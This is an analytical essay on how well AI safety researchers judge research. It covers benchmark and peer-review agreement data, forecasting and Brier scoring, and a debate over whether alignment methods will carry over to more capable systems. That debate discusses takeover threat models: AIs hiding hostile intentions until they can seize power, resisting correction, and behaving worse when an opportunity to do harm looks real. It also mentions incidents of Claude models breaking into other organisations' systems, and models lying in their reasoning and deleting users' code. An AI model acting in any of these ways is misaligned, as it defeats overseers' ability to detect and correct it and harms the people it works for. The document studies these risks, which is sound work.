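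A mentor is still worth listening to. He has seen how his own and his students' projects turned out, so he may have learned from many times as many outcomes as she has. He can also explain his judgment. Telling her "this fails because nobody can measure it" gives her a cue as well as a verdict, the kind of feedback Karelaia and Hogarth found most effective. The mentor who recommends guessing in advance also tells students to repeat the reasoning back in their own words until they have it right.

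Some researchers think listening to mentors does more harm than good. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who says most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that people at first dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed. He also thinks many doctoral students would struggle to set their own direction from the start. But he advises researchers to ask how their community's taste has been wrong in recent years, because their own taste probably comes from the people around them.

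### How far safety researchers agree

If mentors' judgments are to replace results, mentors should at least agree with one another. The most direct evidence on this comes from *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark Baig, Joren and Benton built to measure how well language models predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. To do so, they had to find out how consistent the researchers' preferences were.

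Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them. One question, for example, was what research would help a company whose defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Claude then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection reduced these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words for 45 questions. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. They think this made the proposals better but less novel, so the set probably contains few of the unconventional ideas that Szegedy had in mind.

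Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, a typical language-model idea, to 5, something a full-time alignment researcher might propose. They also reported their confidence on each topic. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

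Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had judged the same proposals separately.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
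| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% (18 comparisons) |

The researchers' first impressions agreed about as often as two coin flips would, which is 50% of the time. One reason may be that the proposals were similar in quality, since nearly three-quarters of the scores were 2 or 3. The short reading time probably contributed too.

Agreement across all preferences fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. Discussion seems to have helped only the people who were still very sure afterwards. The confidence that researchers felt before talking to anyone was a weak guide even to agreement. Confidence that remains after an argument with a colleague may be worth more, since people who were still very sure agreed 68% of the time, although that figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

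#### What the 77% measures

Baig and colleagues report that human experts reach 77% on the finished benchmark. To build it, they kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The 77% is how often researchers in the other discussion pairs scored the same proposal higher.

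The researchers made roughly 540 comparisons between proposals answering the same question (three pairs for each of 45 questions, with four researchers each), and only 19 passed the filter. Most of the benchmark's 92 pairs therefore combine proposals from different questions. The 77% is how often researchers agree when one of them sees a large difference and feels sure of it. The table above is a better guide to an ordinary choice between two reasonable proposals.

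The figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues calculated it from 85 pairs, which would give a 95% interval of about 68% to 86% if the pairs were independent. But the pairs overlap, because the whole benchmark uses only 50 proposals and some appear in ten pairs. When Baig and colleagues varied which surplus pairs they dropped, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 correct answers, so a model that scores well on TASTE is largely predicting two people's preferences.

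#### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers preferred the better ones. Their 77% agreement only limits their average accuracy to between 11.5% and 88.5%. When two researchers disagree about a pair, exactly one is right, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

We can narrow this down by assuming the researchers' errors are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and we can solve for p. The table lists p for TASTE and for reviewers of finished papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time, across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

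| Judgments | Agreement | Possible range of accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions of safety proposals | 53% | 23.5% to 76.5% | 62% |
| Reviewers' comparisons of finished papers | 61% | 19.5% to 80.5% | 73% |
| TASTE's filtered pairs | 77% | 11.5% to 88.5% | 87% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same places are likely to share some mistakes, and shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' study of competing methods, the experts agreed more often than chance would predict, but the majority was right only about half the time.

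#### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
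| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which people can fix by reading more carefully and checking the literature. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, and a researcher could learn from the results if somebody ran them. But when researchers disagree about how to weigh importance against tractability, no result would show either of them to be wrong. In those cases, taste is partly a matter of values, and a hit rate can't measure it.

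#### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Only Claude Fable 5, the best of them, scored above the range that guessing would produce, and only narrowly. Even its score is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some reason to think that the result was more than luck.

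Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues showed some models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes. A good rule of this kind would make a model agree with that researcher more often without making it a better judge of research.

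TASTE is still useful for its stated purpose. If a model could predict what an experienced researcher would say, it could give quick feedback in her place. But it would pass on her mistakes as well as her insights, as would a student who learned to predict her judgments.

### Measures based on what researchers published

Another way to measure taste is to compare a judge's ideas with the work researchers later did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and scored each one by how closely it matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models picked up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

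This is also a measure of agreement. A proposal can fail to match because it is bad or because the community overlooked it. *IdeaTaste* addresses this with a blind review, in which experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests those ideas were weaker. But the experts presumably share their community's taste, so they might also have marked down good ideas that the community had missed. Somebody would have to carry out some of the unmatched proposals to tell these explanations apart.

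An experiment posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The author hid every experiment except the main one in each of four recent alignment papers and asked language models to guess the rest. Together, the models guessed all eight hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another, a study of poisoned seafood recipes. One model suggested reversing that study, so that the seafood recipes were harmless and all the others were harmful. This would sensibly test whether the effect depends on seafood, but the suggestion scored nothing because the paper didn't include it.

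One reader objected that the results might be unsound because a chart showed a model released in October 2025 as having memorised a paper published that December. The author admitted getting the dates wrong. The reader didn't think the error overturned the results, but worried about the small samples. The same reader also made a more general objection, which matters more for measuring taste, that some papers could reasonably have gone in many directions. For those papers, matching the authors' choices shows how much a model thinks like them. Perhaps for this reason, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers.

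*rTaste* (2026) mentions TasteVal, a benchmark that avoids this problem. It measures how efficiently a model's own experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed task, so a model can do well by an unexpected route. People could take the same test. But it works only when the task has a score, and choosing a project often means choosing the task.

### Two committees, the same papers

Machine learning has better data on taste than alignment research does, because its conferences judge thousands of papers a year and their organisers have run experiments on the judging. NeurIPS, a leading conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine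 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but if the conference had repeated its reviewing, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. These figures are old. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviewing at another conference, ICLR, from its records for 2017 to 2025. The two committees it simulated disagreed about as much as those in the 2021 experiment.

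Committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the papers that both reviewed for a talk or special mention, and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A researcher choosing the single best project from a list of good ones faces a similar problem.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They split each reviewer's score into a part shared with the paper's other reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a part particular to that reviewer and paper. After they removed harshness, the shared and individual parts were about equal.

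Learning about a disagreement rarely changed anyone's mind. In 2021, the organisers showed the senior committee members who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of replies, the members said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45%, they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they said the other committee was right. With no later result to show who was right, they could learn little from the second opinion.

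### What authors think of their own papers

Authors can overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, even though they know the papers far better than reviewers do. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS authors in 2021 how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers. The question included the acceptance rate from recent years, about 21%. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8%.

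Some authors may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers, though the organisers promised that reviewers wouldn't see them. Responses covered only 26.7% of author-paper pairs, and the people who replied may have been unusually hopeful. Even so, these problems are unlikely to fully explain such a large error, and experience reduced it only a little.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33, and those who were ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. An author who answered every question with the 21% stated in it would have averaged about 0.2.

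These forecasts were partly about the reviewers, but authors also judged quality inconsistently. When two co-authors ranked a pair of papers they had written together, they disagreed 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively. If so, the question of which research project is better would sometimes have no correct answer.

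### Taste compared with later results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly because both accept papers for having long reference lists. So they compared the 2014 review scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, but they come from people outside the committee.

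For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one quantity hardly varies. But reviewers' answers to a separate question about a paper's likely impact predicted the accepted papers' citations only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16.

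Among the accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that such papers attract more citations. The result doesn't mean that confident reviewers had better taste, since their confidence doesn't measure whether they liked the paper.

In a later study, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to ICML 2023, another leading conference. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. This is the best evidence here that researchers' taste reflects something real about research. It may overstate their skill, because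 authors can promote their favourites and cite them in their own later papers. A few very popular papers can also strongly affect average citation counts. And the authors ranked finished papers after seeing the results, which a researcher choosing a project can't do.

The 2021 survey of authors also suggests that people judge weak work more accurately than strong work. When authors put a paper's chance of acceptance at 35% or less, their forecasts matched acceptance rates fairly well. Above 35%, forecasts had no relationship to acceptance, so papers given an 80% chance did no better than papers given 50%. Few authors gave low forecasts, and these were again judgments about finished papers. Still, the results give a researcher some reason to take her doubts about a project more seriously than her enthusiasm.

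Acting on other people's doubts about a project requires more caution. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. A research group that drops the ideas its members collectively judge to be weak will probably save a lot of time, but it will occasionally drop one of its best.

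## Judging whether a method will hold on more capable systems

When a method, such as a training recipe that stops models deceiving users, works on today's models, researchers have to judge whether it will still work on far more capable systems. They often make this judgment, because much of alignment research is preparation for such systems. They get some feedback on the other four judgments, though it may be slow or misleading. They can't yet check their intuitions about the systems that matter most here, because those systems don't exist.

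Kahneman and Klein's firefighters in the damaged skyscraper are in a similar position. A commander's feeling that the floor will hold comes from experience in other buildings. There may likewise be regularities in how safety methods behave as models become more capable, but researchers have not yet had the chance to learn them.

Klein adds that real experts can often tell when a case is unlike any they know. Some physicians notice that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and search deliberately for the diagnosis. An alignment researcher with this skill still couldn't say whether her method would hold, but she would know that her hunch was based on a different kind of case.

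Researchers disagree about whether they can prepare for very capable AI by working on more and more capable systems.

### Learning from each generation

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a case that researchers can judge whether a method will hold on more capable systems. The company argued that science usually advances by constantly checking ideas against "ground truth", which in AI safety mostly means training and testing models. It wanted to study how safety methods change as models grow, partly because some methods don't work on small models at all. It also planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into small models and measure how these traits vary with model size, so that researchers could anticipate sudden failures in larger models.

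This could train researchers' intuition, though Anthropic didn't present it that way. A researcher could write down how well she expects a method to work on the next model, then check when the model arrives. Developers replace their models every few months, so she would get several answers a year, far more feedback than she gets on her choice of projects. She would get more still if she followed several methods.

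*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this kind of learning will not be enough. An alignment researcher defended it in a response, *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. The reviewer's argument has three steps:

- AI capabilities have so far grown quickly but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. There is unlikely to be a single day when AI goes from harmless to able to take over the world.
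- Developers keep giving models longer tasks and more independence. If alignment methods are failing, the failures will therefore grow in size where people can see them, from leaked private data to more serious accidents, long before one could kill everyone.
- For a disaster to come without warning, one generation after another would have to hide its intentions perfectly, while still making mistakes at everything else.

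On this view, researchers only ever have to generalise from the problems they have already met to the next one, not from today's jailbreaks to a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If disaster came anyway, the reviewer thinks it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all". The reviewer accepts that the lessons may not carry over if future systems require a completely different approach, but thinks those systems would then be further away.

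Even if the reviewer is right, a good record supports a prediction about the next model much better than one about a distant model. Suppose that a method has worked on all n generations so far, and that a researcher has no other information about it. If every generation is an equally hard test, and she began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the chance that it will also work on the next k generations is:

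(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

After eight successes, the method has a 90% chance of working on the next generation (9/10), a 69% chance of working on all of the next four (9/13) and a 53% chance of working on all of the next eight (9/17). A researcher who tests the method on each generation can correct her mistakes along the way, but one who judges a system eight generations away has to rely on the 53% estimate. A single step can also surprise people. Training on insecure code barely affected weak models but made stronger ones broadly malicious.

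The formula also depends on the assumption that the generations are alike, which Yudkowsky rejects.

### Why the decisive step may be different

Yudkowsky set out his position in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. He accepts that researchers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems, but argues that once a system can kill everyone, a large enough mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. Without retries, their methods have to work on what he calls the first critical try.

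A hunch can be right even when there is only one try, just as a fire crew might judge its first skyscraper fire correctly. So Yudkowsky also needs to show that the lessons from weaker systems won't transfer to stronger ones, and he gives two main reasons.

First, some problems appear late. A sufficiently capable system might behave better than it otherwise would to fool its developers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the problems with superintelligence will appear only after it. Yudkowsky makes clear that this is a guess made for lack of better information, so it illustrates the argument but isn't a real estimate.

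The second reason is that a weak system never has a real opportunity to seize power. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, compares this to choosing a dictator. Before putting your colleague Bob in charge of the country, you test him by making him mock dictator of your town. Even if he behaves well, the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing that it has a real opportunity, and train it to decline, but this tests only an AI that is easy to fool. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, which nobody could have tested in the situation that matters.

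Yudkowsky argues that researchers used to systems that can't do much harm will be outside their own experience when they start working with dangerous ones, and that their ways of working may fail. For Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, this mismatch would make the researchers' earlier experience a wicked learning environment.

#### Space probes and partial transfer

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky replies to the argument from successive generations by comparing alignment to spaceflight. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum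 chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well. Yudkowsky says this knowledge is why the mission came so close to succeeding. But the tests on Earth had not reproduced the exact flight conditions.

Another of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to receive new software from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Similarly, a plan to fix an AI's faults as they appear will fail if one of the faults is that the AI resists being fixed.

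These examples are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that failure is likely. The reviewer complains that the 2025 book dwells on accidents and ignores the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came home. Yudkowsky himself says that space probes succeed more often than not, but he argues that their engineers start from designs that should work for well-understood reasons, whereas AI developers understand their systems much less well. Whether a researcher accepts the comparison therefore depends largely on how well she thinks the field understands AI.

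#### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that researchers can learn something from weaker systems, and that an error could be too severe to recover from. One commenter on *Irretrievability* said the remaining disagreement was over how much of what they learn carries over to more capable systems, and doubted that Yudkowsky's arguments could settle it.

Another commenter, replying to the reviewer, described how the transfer could fail even if capabilities grow smoothly. Suppose AI systems above capability level X can reliably hide hostile intentions, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study hostile systems only below X. Because the systems below X are the ones that get caught, they might be a poor guide to the more capable ones.

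Between X and Y, the methods would pass every test. This quick, consistent feedback would make researchers more confident with each generation, although the methods might have stopped working long before. This would be an especially wicked environment, because researchers' trust would become more misplaced as the record of good results grew.

The reviewer thinks a hostile model is unlikely to wait for later models to act, because it would have to care about nothing except taking over and identify strongly with those models. The reviewer also expects any tendency to pursue hidden goals to change gradually between generations, so people would notice it early. Researchers will probably get to study real cases of AI systems hiding their intentions, in the reviewer's view, but the work could easily go badly because they may be in a great hurry and have few capable models to study.

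### Evidence that would favour each view

Clean test results do little to show whether a method works or the models have learned to hide its failures, because they are likely in both cases. Suppose a researcher thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If she would see a clean result 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, a clean result should raise her confidence in the method from 50% to only about 51%.

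Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It expected some models to appear aligned even on very hard tests, and thought only work on models' internals had a realistic chance of showing which scenario was real. But researchers can misread a model's internals too, as the saliency maps showed.

More useful evidence would come from observations that the two views predict differently.

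| Favours learning from each generation | Favours a decisive difference |
|---|---|
| Researchers record how well they expect methods to work on the next model, and become more accurate over time | Forecasts that were accurate for several generations suddenly fail |
| Faults first appear in small, visible incidents and grow gradually | Researchers discover that a serious fault had gone undetected through several generations of tests |
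| Models behave the same way whether or not they believe an opportunity to do harm is real | Models behave worse when they believe that the opportunity is real |

The incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems are evidence for both sides. They were visible failures that fell far short of catastrophe, the kind the reviewer expects to see first. But Anthropic's audits had given no warning that such severe misalignment was possible.

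A reviewer accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a view that no evidence from current models could change, and asked what evidence would change it. One sceptic replied that their expectations would shift substantially if models had near-zero failure rates on tasks they can already do. For example, models would have to stop lying in their written reasoning and stop deleting users' code. The sceptic also suggested an alternative, complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. Even then, the sceptic's overall view would probably stay the same. This is a reasonable test of whether developers can do the easy version of the job, but passing it wouldn't rule out failure on more capable systems.

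The right-hand column also has a practical drawback. If Yudkowsky is right, the clearest evidence for his view may arrive only when it is too late to act on it, so a researcher can't treat the absence of that evidence as a strong reason to trust her methods.

### Long-range political forecasts

Political experts have long had to judge situations with no exact precedent, and researchers have measured how well they do. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of long-term political and economic forecasts, highly educated and experienced specialists were no more accurate than untrained people who read newspapers.

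Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for the experts' failures, which were so consistent that the two thought history must be too complex for anyone to forecast over long periods. They called the task "simply impossible". As an example, they ask readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

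Their explanation is plausible, but the experts' failure doesn't prove it. By their own account, skill requires both a regular environment and a good chance to learn, and long-term forecasters had neither quick nor frequent feedback. The forecasters could therefore have failed even if there was something to learn.

Later forecasting tournaments gave people that opportunity. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a competition in which teams forecast hundreds of world events. Most questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the most successful team, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They found that about an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities made people's forecasts roughly 10% more accurate, and that working in teams also helped.

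They also named the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. If these forecasters had only been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but they stayed well ahead. This is strong evidence that some people are skilled at forecasting political events up to about a year ahead.

The tournaments therefore show that short-range political forecasts can be accurate. They also support the condition about feedback, since the forecasters made many specific predictions, learned the outcomes and received scores. But they don't contradict Kahneman and Klein's claim about the long term. Tetlock has since written that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance at about five years. The tournaments also give little support to intuition, because the best forecasters typically worked slowly and deliberately, starting from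 how often similar events had happened, breaking questions into parts and revising their estimates often.

"Will this method still work on the model released six months from now?" resembles a forecasting tournament question. A researcher could answer dozens like it, find out how she did, and perhaps become good at them. "Will it work on a superintelligence?" is much more like Tetlock's long-range questions, and researchers have even less to learn from than political forecasters, who can at least study past wars and elections.

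For AI, though, time is a poor measure of how hard a forecast is. The political questions are difficult because a lot can change before the answer arrives, and AI can change a lot within a year. A forecast about a system two years away could be as hard as a political forecast over a much longer period if that system is very different from anything researchers have tested.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

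To judge whether a method will hold, a researcher also needs some idea of how capable the next systems will be. Past forecasts suggest that experts underestimate progress, at least in the near term. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both AI experts and superforecasters thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

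One result is not enough to establish a pattern, and an expert on AI in general may know little about competition mathematics. But forecasts like this one can be checked against what happens, so experts can learn from them. An expert whose estimates are too low year after year can raise them, even if she never works out why they were low. A researcher who judged her method safe because she expected slow progress should raise her estimates too.

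Forecasts of AGI offer no such lesson, because none has resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. They found that forecasters have no outcomes to calibrate against, though they can show how the forecasts have changed.

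| Milestone, in surveys of AI researchers | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

A forecast that moved 13 years in a single year was probably not very well founded. The 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 forecasts also seems doubtful. Full automation requires companies to adopt the technology too, but seven decades is a long time for that. Describing the same milestone differently in a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of rapid progress did.

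The direction of the changes is also informative. If forecasters already make full use of the evidence they have, new evidence should be about as likely to push their estimates later as earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. They treat this agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That independence is doubtful, since the forecasters presumably read one another's work. Still, the pattern fits the Olympiad forecasts, which also underestimated progress.

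Sarma and colleagues think that some inputs to these forecasts have predictive value, including trends in computing power and the regular improvement of performance with scale. So the capabilities of the next few models may be fairly predictable. But they also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Incompatible forecasts can't all be right, so some of these experts must be badly wrong, and nobody can yet tell which.

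Researchers' opinions about alignment itself have moved just as sharply. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that some researchers now think most of the work is done. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He may have good reasons, but no outcome will clearly show which estimate was better. Nobody would be left to compare them after extinction, and survival would be only about 1.7 times as likely under the new estimate as under the old one (93.5% against 55%, using midpoints).

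## How to score a researcher's hunches

Most of a researcher's hunches concern results she will see within days or months, unlike an estimate of the chance of human extinction, which nobody can grade. She can find out how good these hunches are by writing each one down with a probability before the result arrives, then checking how the predictions turned out.

### What to write down

Each entry needs a prediction, a probability, the kind of judgment involved and the evidence that will settle it. For example, a researcher might write: "Training on this dataset will raise the model's sycophancy score on our standard test by at least five points. 70%. Effects of fine-tuning." When the result comes in, she marks the prediction true or false and leaves the rest of the entry unchanged.

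The five-point margin matters because test scores vary by chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing machine learning experiments. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score changed from one run to the next, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. If a score moves by two points when only the random seed changes, a prediction that a useless method "will score higher" comes true about half the time.

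The kind of judgment matters because a researcher can be skilled at some judgments and not others, which is called fractionated expertise. If she predicts the effects of fine-tuning well but project schedules badly, averaging all her predictions would hide both facts.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Rastogi and colleagues used it to grade authors' forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

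Suppose a researcher makes ten predictions at 80% and six come true. The six successes each contribute (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the four failures each contribute (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Her score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. This is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time, because she was overconfident.

| Forecasts for ten experiments, six of which succeed | Brier score |
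|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.28 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four succeed), 40% for the other five (two succeed) | 0.20 |

The researcher in the third row is perfectly calibrated, but she scores only slightly better than the one who always says 50%, because she can't tell which experiments will succeed. The researcher in the last row is equally well calibrated and has some ability to tell which experiments will succeed.

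A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or by hedging. If an event has a true chance p and she gives it a probability q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the event, so she does best by reporting the chance she really believes, which makes (q − p)² zero. In the example above, p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, so the score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, where the 0.04 comes from her overconfidence.

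### Comparing the score with a simple rule

A score of 0.20 is good for some questions and poor for others, so a researcher needs something to compare it with. The natural choice is the base rate, which is how often that kind of event usually happens.

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of 740 newly registered medical trials for three forecasts about their own trial. Once the results were in, they compared the accuracy of the leaders' forecasts with that of a rule that always gave the base rate from other trials.

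| Forecast about the leader's own trial | Average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' Brier score | Base-rate rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main result will favour the new treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The trial will recruit as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The trial will finish on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The leaders were far worse at forecasting schedules than at forecasting the science, and even on the science they did no better overall than the rule. But they ranked outcomes fairly well. In a pair of trials where one succeeded and one did not, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. Their probabilities were too high, though. A researcher who finds the same pattern in her own record should keep using her hunches but lower her probabilities.

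Only 16.7% of the leaders Benjamin and colleagues approached replied. Each respondent forecast a single trial, so the scores describe the group and can't be used to pick out its good forecasters.

Numerical predictions need a slightly different comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn asked language models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments from the plan and the earlier scores in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next in that run. Always predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.561. After re-running 24 of the experiments nine times each, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211, because an experiment's score varies when it is repeated. An average error of 0.3 would therefore be excellent, but it might seem mediocre without those two figures.

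### How many predictions it takes

A good score over ten predictions may be luck. To see how many predictions a researcher needs, suppose she answers n yes-or-no questions that a guesser would get right half the time. The guesser's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher must beat 50% by at least 1.96 standard errors.

If she is really right 60% of the time, her own accuracy varies around 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. To pass the test 80% of the time, her true accuracy must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold. The ten-point gap between 60% and 50% has to cover both distances:

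0.10 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / √n

This gives √n = 13.9, so she needs about 194 predictions. The same calculation for other levels of skill gives:

| True accuracy | Predictions needed | Time at five a working day | Time at four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 157 days | 196 years |
| 60% | 194 | 39 days | 48.5 years |
| 70% | 47 | 10 days | 12 years |
| 80% | 20 | 4 days | 5 years |

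Judgments are easy to score when the results arrive within hours. A researcher who predicts five experimental results a day would know within about two months whether she is right 60% of the time. She could repeat the test when a new generation of models arrives to see whether she still predicts as well.

For judgments whose results take months, such as the choice of a project, a personal record can reveal only very strong skill. Someone who is right about 60% of her projects would need longer than a career to show that she does better than chance. A short record can't show that a colleague's taste is worthless either. A senior researcher's three successful projects are almost no evidence of good judgment, because someone who is guessing would make three correct calls in a row one time in eight.

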